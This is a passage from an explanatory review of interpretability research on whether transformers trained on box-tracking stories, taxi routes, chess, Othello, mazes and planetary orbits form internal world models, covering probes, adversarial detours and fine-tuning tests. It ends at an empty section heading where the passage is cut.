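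The mechanism for adding objects fits this account. Tang and colleagues traced which attention heads the model needs to retrieve the watch after "Put the watch into Box 1", and which it needs to retrieve an object from the initial description. The two sets share many heads in the later stages. The heads in the earliest stage differ but have a similar function, connecting an object to a box number. "Put the watch into Box 1" therefore works much like another line of the description, which the model can find later.

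### Removing an object from every box

Retrieval alone can't handle "Remove the jar from Box 2", since the description still connects the jar with Box 2. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for the jar with and without this sentence. The sentence lowered the jar's rank among the possible answers, as it should. But the jar's rank also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box the question wasn't about.

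Probes detected a "removed" tag at both the word for the object and the box number. When the researchers erased the tag at the object in an early layer, the model named the removed object again. Erasing the tag at the box number did not have this effect, even when they erased it across many layers or pushed the activations towards the opposite label. The model therefore uses the tag at the object to answer this question, not the one at the box number. The object's tag marks the jar as removed but does not link the removal to Box 2.

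In the original task, this shortcut always works because no object appears twice. Tang and colleagues worked out where it should fail and wrote 300 texts for each case. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Case | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. The text removes it from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
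| Two objects with the same name | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| An object that comes back | The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The first case is a little unfair because the instruction makes no sense and a reader might suspect a mistake, but the second case doesn't have this problem. Erasing the tag corrected about three quarters of both models' errors in the second case and about 60% to 65% in the first. It corrected only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's errors in the third case, where the model also has to track which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made errors in the third case, so it must have some way of using the order of events that a simple tag doesn't provide.

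### Answering without a standing picture

A model may answer a new question about a text by searching the text for whatever the question requires. The theory allows this for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model had represented the whole situation before the question came.

One likely reason the Othello network computes a board at every move is that discs all over the board affect which moves are legal, so each prediction depends on much of the state. Completing "Box 1 contains the" depends on only one box. The list of Othello moves also never names the discs that change colour, whereas every operation in the box task names the object it affects. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the object gives models less reason to track the changes.

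Searching on demand helps with novel queries because the model doesn't have to predict what a question will be about. The whole text remains available, including details that no earlier prediction needed. But searching this way doesn't guarantee that answers to different questions agree. When asked about Box 3, the model may leave out the hat although nobody removed it, so that its answers put the hat in no box at all. If the model kept one record of where everything is, it could still be wrong about the hat, but its answers about different boxes would agree.

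It also matters when researchers read the activations. If they find no representation of Box 3 before the model sees the question, the model may still be able to answer a question about Box 3.

### Could the state be somewhere else?

A defender of standing world models could reply that the global probes may have missed the state because it is spread over many tokens or encoded in a way that a linear probe can't read. The Othello results support this reply, since linear probes failed there until researchers found the right labels.

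Tang and colleagues probed the other words of the question and the full stop after the last operation, but none gave better results than the final "the". To test whether removals add up as the text goes on, they probed each operation's box number for the status of every object mentioned so far, and accuracy was close to chance. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep a running summary that a linear probe can read from a single token. However, the probes for the contents of individual boxes at earlier operations used only the last layer, while the "removed" tags were clearest around layers 5 to 10. These probes could have missed a record of a box's contents in the middle layers.

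They didn't test a nonlinear probe or one that reads many tokens at once, and such probes can find more. When Li, Nye and Andreas replaced their linear probe on BART with a trained decoder, it recovered the contents of all seven beakers in 53.5% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. But a decoder that reads the activations for the whole text can follow the instructions itself. It got 0% with random initialisation, which shows that pretraining helped but not that BART had already worked out the result.

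A more serious limitation is that the models performed poorly at the task. Tang and colleagues ran the global and local probes without worked examples in the prompt. Under those conditions, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of a box less than 30% of the time, even leaving out empty boxes, and Llama-3.1-70B did so between 26% and 56% of the time. A model that fails at a task may not build the state that the task requires. Worked examples raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy considerably and seemed to change how removal works in CodeLlama-13B, so the probes might give different results with worked examples in the prompt.

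The errors on the three new cases are better evidence against the reply because they don't depend on any probe. If the models answered from an accurate record of every box, they would still report the pill in Box 3 after one was removed from Box 0. However such a record might be encoded, the models either don't have it or don't rely on it for these answers. But Llama-3.1-70B got most of the cases with two pills right. Tang and colleagues also found signs of a second removal mechanism that does take account of the box, although it is usually too weak to override the tag.

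## Detours and adversarial games

Language models that can follow a story about boxes make mistakes when two of the boxes each hold a pill, because a shortcut that usually works now gives the wrong answer. Researchers have similarly tested models trained on routes and games by keeping the training task but putting the model in an unusual situation, then checking whether it still follows the rules. A model that relies on an accurate internal map or board should still follow them, since they haven't changed.

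### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence lists a start and a destination, then the turns as compass directions such as "N" or "SW", then a token that ends the ride. They built three datasets. The first contains the shortest path between the start and end of each real taxi ride. The second contains shortest paths on maps whose streets they randomly lengthened to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks of up to 100 steps, with the stopping point listed as the destination.

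All three models did very well by the usual measures. Their top-ranked turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe on the last layer correctly identified the taxi's current intersection 91% to 99% of the time. For new pairs of intersections, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

A model can score well on single moves and still have a bad world model, as the Connect-4 example showed, so Vafa and colleagues also compared longer continuations. For the walker who starts at the left end of a line of five positions, "right, stay" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2, so the same continuations are legal after either. If a model allows "right, right" after one history but not the other, it has made a compression error. Among pairs of histories that lead to the same position, the compression score is the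 share on which the model makes no such error.

Distinction scores use pairs of histories that lead to different states. For example, "right, stay" leads to position 2 and "right, right" leads to position 3. The continuation "left, left" is legal only from position 3. Distinction recall is the share of continuations legal after only one history that the model allows after that history and rejects after the other. Distinction precision takes the continuations that the model allows after only one history and measures what share are legal after only that history. In both tests, a model allows a continuation if it gives each of the continuation's tokens a probability above 1%.

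| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on every measure. The Othello network trained on random games scores 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, which is consistent with the evidence from editing its internal board. The network trained on championship games scores 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

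The low scores for shortest paths result partly from the definition. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would assign zero probability to legal but roundabout turns, so it would reject many continuations that the map allows and have poor distinction recall. The same applies to championship Othello, where players avoid bad moves.

The compression score of 0.50 for random walks also depends on how strict the test is. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted the pair as a failure if any continuation contained a token below the 1% probability threshold. When they compared only the next token, the model scored 100%. With a threshold of one in 10,000, its compression score rose to 0.79 while its distinction scores stayed at 1.00 and 0.97. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. No threshold gave the model perfect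 scores on every measure.

### A map drawn from the model's mistakes

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the models' routes imply. They sampled a route for each of 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their mapping procedure started with the real intersections and added each real street that a route followed. When a route made an illegal turn, the procedure added a nonexistent street, choosing the one that let the route continue longest without another error. The random-walk model's map includes streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

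As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent and that its errors were not just occasional slips.

But the control, which relabels random turns, covers only one kind of mistake. It doesn't imitate a driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about which corner they are on. That driver will also try to turn into streets that don't exist, and may keep doing so for several turns.

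### Forced detours

In another test, the researchers let each model plan a route but sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a different legal one. They either picked the replacement at random or used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, which they call an adversarial detour. They made sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the share of valid routes:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
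|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic, random detours | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths, adversarial detours | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic, adversarial detours | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, adversarial detours | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

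Routes in the shortest-path dataset average about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of such routes have no detour, which is close to the share the model completed. A single detour was apparently enough to make the model fail on most of the others.

The random-walk model probably did better because its training included turns that lead away from the destination. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa gives the same explanation for Othello: random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so a model trained on their games sees every kind of legal move. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since the model trained on routes with traffic was the same size and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion.

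### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave them one direction per intersection. They could identify the taxi's position from the strongest direction at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

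They then tested whether the model uses these directions. Suppose the taxi is one turn south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the direction for its real position and add the one for an intersection just west of the destination. If the model uses the edited position, it should now go east. These edits produced the correct turn in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

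The model also represents where streets lead. When the researchers added the direction for one intersection and gave the model a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77% of 8,934 cases. A separate representation, which they call a goal compass, tracks the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of the model's turns were still legal, but the model reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

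According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it stops representing its position correctly. It represents thousands of intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the signal for the true position becomes weak, the direction for another intersection can become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn. The next-token partition therefore shapes the model's map even though the model represents the intersections distinctly.

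The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the routes used to draw the map, but 57% of the illegal turns in those routes occur there. Detours cause errors by pushing the taxi into these situations, not through the effect of any single forced turn.

The compression failures have a similar cause. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. In every pair, they could read the correct intersection from the model's activations after each route. But 94 pairs failed the test because the continuations led the model into situations where it made mistakes. Moving the destination further away cut the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model almost always represented its location correctly at the start of the continuation.

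To test the diagnosis, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn:

| Measure | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This supports their explanation, but many failures remain even when the researchers give the model its location. The diagnosis by Vafa and colleagues seems right for the other two models, which were trained on shortest paths, with or without traffic. In those models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, and could read off the full set of legal turns for about a fifth.

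Further training can also reduce the failures. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary next-token model then produced valid routes 85% of the time when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. A model also trained to predict its own next activations reached 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 74% in the original study, because Teoh, Tomar and colleagues tested the models on pairs of intersections unlike those in the training data, whereas Vafa and colleagues used pairs from their ordinary test set.

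### Chess against an adversary

Random detours may miss a model's worst errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity searched for such errors in chess models. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that can be legally continued, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound. The definition doesn't require the model to recognise every legal move, and it uses no probability threshold.

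They trained 24 models, using six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contain random games (500,000, two million and ten million), and three contain games by people or chess programs. One training method is ordinary next-token prediction, and another teaches the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. The other two are the same methods with a board probe added and trained together with the model.

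In each test, the model plays Black against an adversary that makes only legal moves. The adversary wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. The table gives the adversary's success rates against two next-token models, each over 1,000 games. The first model, trained on ten million random games, started from openings in its training data. The second, trained on 16 million human games, started after 60 random moves.

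| Adversary | How it chooses White's move | Random games | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move oracle | Gives the model the highest probability of a particular illegal reply | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Random move | Picks any legal move | 67.3% | 49.5% |
| Board state oracle | Makes the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible | 54.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial detours | Picks the legal move the model ranks lowest | 51.6% | 37.4% |
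| Sequence model move | Picks the legal move the model ranks highest | 17.2% | 35.1% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The 97.2% is striking because the same model made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. But about half of its losses to the strongest adversary came from wrongly predicting that the game had ended.

The strongest adversary beat the model trained on human games less than 40% of the time from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this model steers games towards positions like those in its training data, where it can predict good moves without having fully learned the rules. The adversary's higher success rate after random openings supports this.

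Models can also fail without an adversary. When each model played both sides from a familiar opening, the one trained on ten million random games made an error in 26% of games, and the one trained on human games did so in 43%.

### Boards that the probe finds but the model may not use

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards read by their probes have no causal role in most of the models. One reason is that the board state oracle made the probe's reading worse but was less successful than random moves against both models in the table. When it did provoke an illegal move from the model trained on ten million random games, that move was legal on the probe's mistaken board only 14% of the time, so the model was usually not following that board.

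Training the probe together with the model raised the probe's accuracy on that model from 96% to almost 100%, but the strongest adversary still won 97.6% of the time. The researchers also compared the change in final-layer activations that would improve the probe's answer with the change that would improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so the probe and the output seem to rely on different information.

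Karvonen, by contrast, erased pieces from a chess model's internal board, and the model usually made moves that were legal without those pieces. The two results may be compatible. Karvonen edited activations directly, while Balogh and Jelasity made no edits, probed only the last layer, and inferred from other evidence that the board had no causal role. In the Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues, edits worked in the middle layers but not in the last two. The chess models may likewise use a board in their middle layers but no longer use it by the last one.

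Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen labelled them by whose turn it was. This difference probably matters less, because their probes were about as accurate as Karvonen's. Editing the middle layers of the 24 models would be a more direct test. Until someone does that, I think the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the board in the last layer has little to do with the next move.

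### Adding a passage to a maze

In mazes, too, a model can fail for a reason other than a bad world model. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two models trained on small mazes. The input lists every pair of connected squares, then a start and a target, and the model has to produce the path between them. The two models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of test mazes.

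The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find components of the activations that each represent one connection. Switching on the component for a missing connection could make a model take that passage as though it were open. Switching off a component to close a passage worked less well.

One model couldn't solve mazes with more connections than those in its training data, because their descriptions were too long for it. But when Spies and colleagues added a connection by editing the model's activations, which doesn't lengthen the input, it used the connection correctly in 35% of cases. A test based only on the model's answers would have suggested that it couldn't handle the extra connection at all. Most of these edits failed, so the evidence is modest, but it agrees with the taxi results.

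### How much should a failure count?

A model that makes an illegal move on a rare sequence is imperfect but may still be useful. By the definition of Vafa and colleagues, neither the taxi model trained on random walks nor the one trained on shortest paths has a perfect map, but only the first has a map that might be useful to a driver. It completes 97% of its routes when random turns replace half of its own, while the model trained on shortest paths completes 8% when random turns replace a tenth of its own.

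An adversary's win rate is a poor measure of how bad a model is. Among the models trained on ten million random games, the one that learned to spread its probability over all legal moves lost to the strongest adversary 99.2% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary next-token model. But its games lasted an average of 81 moves after the opening, versus 52 for the next-token model. Many models trained this way broke down only after 150 moves, the longest game length in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also report game lengths and sort errors by type. Moving a piece that isn't there suggests that the model's internal board is wrong, while moving a real piece in an impossible way may only mean that the model hasn't learned a rule.

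A fair test should include the error rate per move, how far the situation is from the training data, and how much searching the adversary did. The illegal move oracle tries every legal move at every turn and reads the model's probabilities for the replies, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails in normal use. Researchers should also compare the model with a perfect predictor of its training data, which might not give every legal move a high probability. Before concluding that the model's map or board is wrong, they should look inside the model for other causes, such as a weak position signal or an input that is too long.

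How strict the standard should be depends on who chooses the situations. Errors that take a long search to find are tolerable for someone who asks about ordinary positions, but not for someone who relies on the model while an opponent chooses its inputs.

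## Fine-tuning a trained model on new questions about the same world

Detours and adversaries put a model in unusual situations, but it still has to choose the next turn or move. Fine-tuning can change the task, for example from predicting Othello moves to naming the player who has more discs. A network with an internal representation of the board that it can use should learn this new task from fewer examples than an untrained network.

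A network may do well or badly on a single question for reasons peculiar to that question. Vafa and colleagues therefore asked a hundred random questions in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the paper with the walk along a line of five positions.

### A hundred random questions

Every learning method has to guess about inputs that its examples don't cover, and the kinds of guesses it tends to make are its inductive bias. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no method guesses better than any other on average if every possible pattern is equally likely, so each method is good only at some patterns. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should favour patterns that depend only on the state of that world. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as other probes do. It works as follows:

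1. Give each state, such as each position on the line, a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Choose 100 sequences and label each one according to the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Record the labels that this copy predicts for a fixed set of other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

If the examples leave out a state, no label for it is right or wrong. Instead of measuring accuracy, the researchers therefore compare the predictions for pairs of sequences, x and x′:

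R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | different states )

Here m(x) is the label that a fine-tuned copy predicts for x, and the probabilities are averages over copies and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often inputs with the same state get the same label, and D-IB measures how often inputs with different states get different labels.

Suppose that five fine-tuned copies made these predictions for four walks along the line:

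| Copy | "Right, stay" (position 2) | "Stay, right" (position 2) | "Right, right" (position 3) | "Right, right, stay" (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each copy has two pairs of walks that end at the same position, which makes ten pairs. Nine of them have matching labels, so R-IB is 0.9. Each copy also has four pairs that end at different positions. The labels differ in six of these 20 pairs, all from copies 3 and 4, so D-IB is 0.3.

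Two random labels match half the time, so without rescaling, a perfect network would have a D-IB of only 0.5, and one that guessed at random would have an R-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect, which gives 0.8 and 0.6 in this example. Neither score means much alone, because a network that always predicts 0 gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while random guessing gives the reverse. On this scale, the two scores add up to about 1 for any network whose predictions are unrelated to the state.

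On the real five-position line, a transformer with random weights scored 0.268 and 0.742, for a total of 1.01. After pretraining on next-token prediction, it scored 0.483 and 0.677, for an only slightly better total of 1.16, even though its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, which is a recurrent network, scored 0.782 and 0.921. The transformer also did worse than the other types of network on shorter lines. This fits the theory, under which only recurrent networks must carry the walker's position forward.

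All the networks did better on shorter lines. Peter Chang, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the model has "a pretty good inductive bias toward the actual state" with two or three states, but that this gets worse as the number of states increases.

### Good orbits and bad forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that people can also use to answer many other questions. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

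A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens of planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, with positions listed at intervals of a week or six months. The model's predicted positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from predicting that the planets don't move.

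A solar system's state consists of its bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous, so the researchers replaced the random 0s and 1s with random weighted sums of the state. They fine-tuned the network on 100 such datasets and compared it with a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

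They then asked about gravity directly. The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true force vectors for 1% of the observations of the eight planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. A method that looked up the two most similar known states and averaged their forces predicted well from the same examples, so the examples contained enough information.

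In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force from 9,000 simulated systems and two observations from each of 1,000 test systems. Each system's masses are fixed, so only the distance varied among its test predictions. The researchers took five samples of these predictions and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different wrong law each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For the lookup method's predictions, it returned Newton's law all five times.

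The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' suggestion that it applies five laws of its own. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so if the predictions contain large errors, it may fit those errors and return a different formula for each sample.

Three chat models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did little better. They received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text, but most of their answers were poor, so the difficulty may have been recognising that the law applied.

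### Othello after pretraining

Vafa and colleagues ran the test with random labels on five kinds of network trained on Othello, including Mamba and Mamba-2, which are newer designs that pass an internal state from one token to the next, as recurrent networks do. All five picked legal moves more than 99% of the time.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
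|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining on 20 million games made the transformer no better at giving identical boards the same label (R-IB) and worse at distinguishing different boards (D-IB). The other networks improved on R-IB and got worse on D-IB, but the improvement was much larger than the decline only for the RNN and Mamba.

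The pretrained networks merged different boards more when the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for these pairs, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, and all five networks showed this gap. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks' inductive bias is towards the next-token partition, which groups boards by their legal moves. However, the networks still distinguished many boards within a group. Boards with the same legal moves may also tend to have more discs in common. If so, a network that treats similar boards alike would also show a gap.

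In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The Mamba models often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true one. This also suggests that the networks recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves. But many discs have no effect on which moves are legal, so some boards with random mistakes would also have the same legal moves. Comparing the predictions with randomly altered boards would show how much of the match is due to chance.

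The networks did much better when the questions were ones that a person might ask about a board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer three such questions after every move. These are the transformer's results:

| Question | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
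| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining improved all five kinds of network on all three questions. The Othello network's training in predicting moves never required it to count discs, so these questions were new to it, but that training evidently helped it learn the answers.

This is hard to reconcile with the test on random labels, where pretraining made the transformer worse. Vafa and colleagues write that networks that do better on the inductive bias probe also do better on the three questions. They summarise the probe's scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy. They give the correlations without signs, but the scores they publish for the ten networks show that all three are negative, so networks with better probe scores tended to do worse on ordinary questions about the board. The correlations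 stay negative even without the untrained RNN, which has by far the best ratio, about 23, and the worst accuracy on the edge question.

### Are random labels a fair test?

A possible explanation is that random labels are an unfair test of a network that stores each tile separately, as the board probes suggest the Othello network does. If the fine-tuned network labels boards using a weighted sum of their tiles, two boards that differ in a single disc will have almost the same sum and usually get the same label. A perfect D-IB would require their labels to be unrelated, as if the network had memorised each board as a whole. Counting discs is much easier for such a network because the count is a sum over tiles.

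The choice of test games made this worse. In ordinary games, two sequences almost never lead to the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could get a high R-IB just by checking which moves had been played. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves in different orders. But many of the resulting boards are similar, and a network that treats similar boards alike will have a low D-IB on them.

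Storing tiles separately doesn't explain the transformer's R-IB of 0.703, however. If its labels depended only on the board, identical boards would always get identical labels, no matter how it stored them. More examples made this problem worse. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853. As it learned to tell more sequences apart, it increasingly gave different labels to the same board reached by different moves. Its activations contain information about the order of the moves as well as the board, and fine-tuning on 100 or 500 random labels doesn't train it to ignore the order.

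This also helps reconcile the result with the linear probes that read 99.6% of tiles correctly. A researcher who trains a board probe specifies which facts it should read and gives it plenty of examples. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-checked the probes on the released Othello network, used about 4,700 labelled positions for each tile and notes that the original work used more. By contrast, Vafa and colleagues gave their transformer 100 yes-or-no labels for whole boards. Each of its layers produces 768 activations, and 100 labels are too few to determine a weighted sum of that many numbers. A network can therefore represent the board accurately but not always rely on that representation when it learns something new.

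The results on the three ordinary questions show that fine-tuning can use information from pretraining, at least when the questions are suitable. They don't show how few examples this takes, which would distinguish a board representation the model can already use from one it has to learn to read during fine-tuning.

### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

If fine-tuning fails, the network may have lost the relevant information during fine-tuning. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the experiment with planets, comparing several ways of getting the gravitational force from a pretrained network and testing them on 50 sets of orbits unlike those it had trained on.

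| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the planets' positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning the whole network changed its deeper layers most. In those layers, a planet's speed and its distance from its star became harder to find in single neurons, while the masses stayed as easy to find as before. A network can't apply Newton's law of gravitation without the distance. Internò and colleagues attribute the change to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

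In one case, fine-tuning made a network look better than it was. Several networks trained to predict supernova explosions did badly at that task, and linear probes for the explosions' internal energy reached correlations of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to predict the energy from the new labels, as a powerful probe can.

The planetary comparison may exaggerate the damage. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues chose for force vectors, and larger updates tend to overwrite more of what a network has learned. The linear probe used by Internò and colleagues also seems to have trained on more varied orbits than the fine-tuned network did. The probe's success doesn't show that the network can answer questions about the force, which is what fine-tuning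 was meant to test.

Erasure doesn't explain the Othello results well, either. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps. Between 10 and 500 steps, one of the pretrained transformer's scores fell from 0.775 to 0.714, but the other rose from 0.585 to 0.629. If fine-tuning were gradually erasing the model's representation of the board, the scores should have been clearly better after 10 steps than after 500.

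Fine-tuning also doesn't normally erase so much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning mostly reused what the original network already computed. In one, linear probes trained on a language model often still worked after the model had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. If fine-tuning fails, a researcher can check for erasure by running the same probe before and after it.

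### Ellipses instead of forces

The planetary network may not have learned anything like Newton's law before fine-tuning. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Vafa and colleagues' training setup made the network less likely to learn about forces, and that three changes can correct this.

Vafa and colleagues gave the original network positions as tokens, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigning each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than any other two, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to read each bin's coordinate from the list of numbers that represents it in the released network. The R² was only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

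To study this further, they trained small networks on simple waves and found that the error in the learned map follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues seem to go too far in calling a poor map a deal breaker. They argue that a network can't calculate a force without knowing the distance, but they examined only the numbers that enter the first layer. The network predicted positions almost perfectly despite the poor map, so later layers must make up for much of its error. Internò and colleagues could also read the force fairly well from a deeper layer of such a network.

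The simplest remedy is to give the network coordinates instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted orbits better than those that used tokens, at every training set size tested.

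Even then, the network apparently predicted the orbit by fitting an ellipse and continuing it, rather than by working with forces. With 100 past positions available, its activations encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, its activations encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

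A standard approximation shows why. If a planet's positions at two successive times are r(t − Δt) and r(t), its next position is

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

where a(t) is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The network receives both positions, so the acceleration is the only thing it still has to work out. Limiting the context made the force part of the trained task, and a question about the force is then no longer very novel. With more positions, the network has another way to predict, and a better one, since the networks with longer contexts were more accurate.

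Liu and colleagues measured their success with linear probes rather than new tasks. They didn't fine-tune the short-context network to output forces, so nobody knows whether it would do better on Vafa and colleagues' questions. They acknowledge that their method shows only implicit knowledge. Their simulations were also simpler, because every sun had the same mass and the network never had to infer it from the orbit.

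Liu argues in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that many world models can serve equally well for a single task. People can predict the path of a ball without using Newton's equations, for instance. To get a network to learn forces, Liu suggests training it on more varied tasks, because fitting ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic motion. A more direct method is to train the network on the state itself. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) did this with a cube puzzle. The cube's state was easier to read from the resulting networks than from one with ordinary fine-tuning, and editing that state inside the networks changed their moves more reliably.

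### Adding Atlantis to the map

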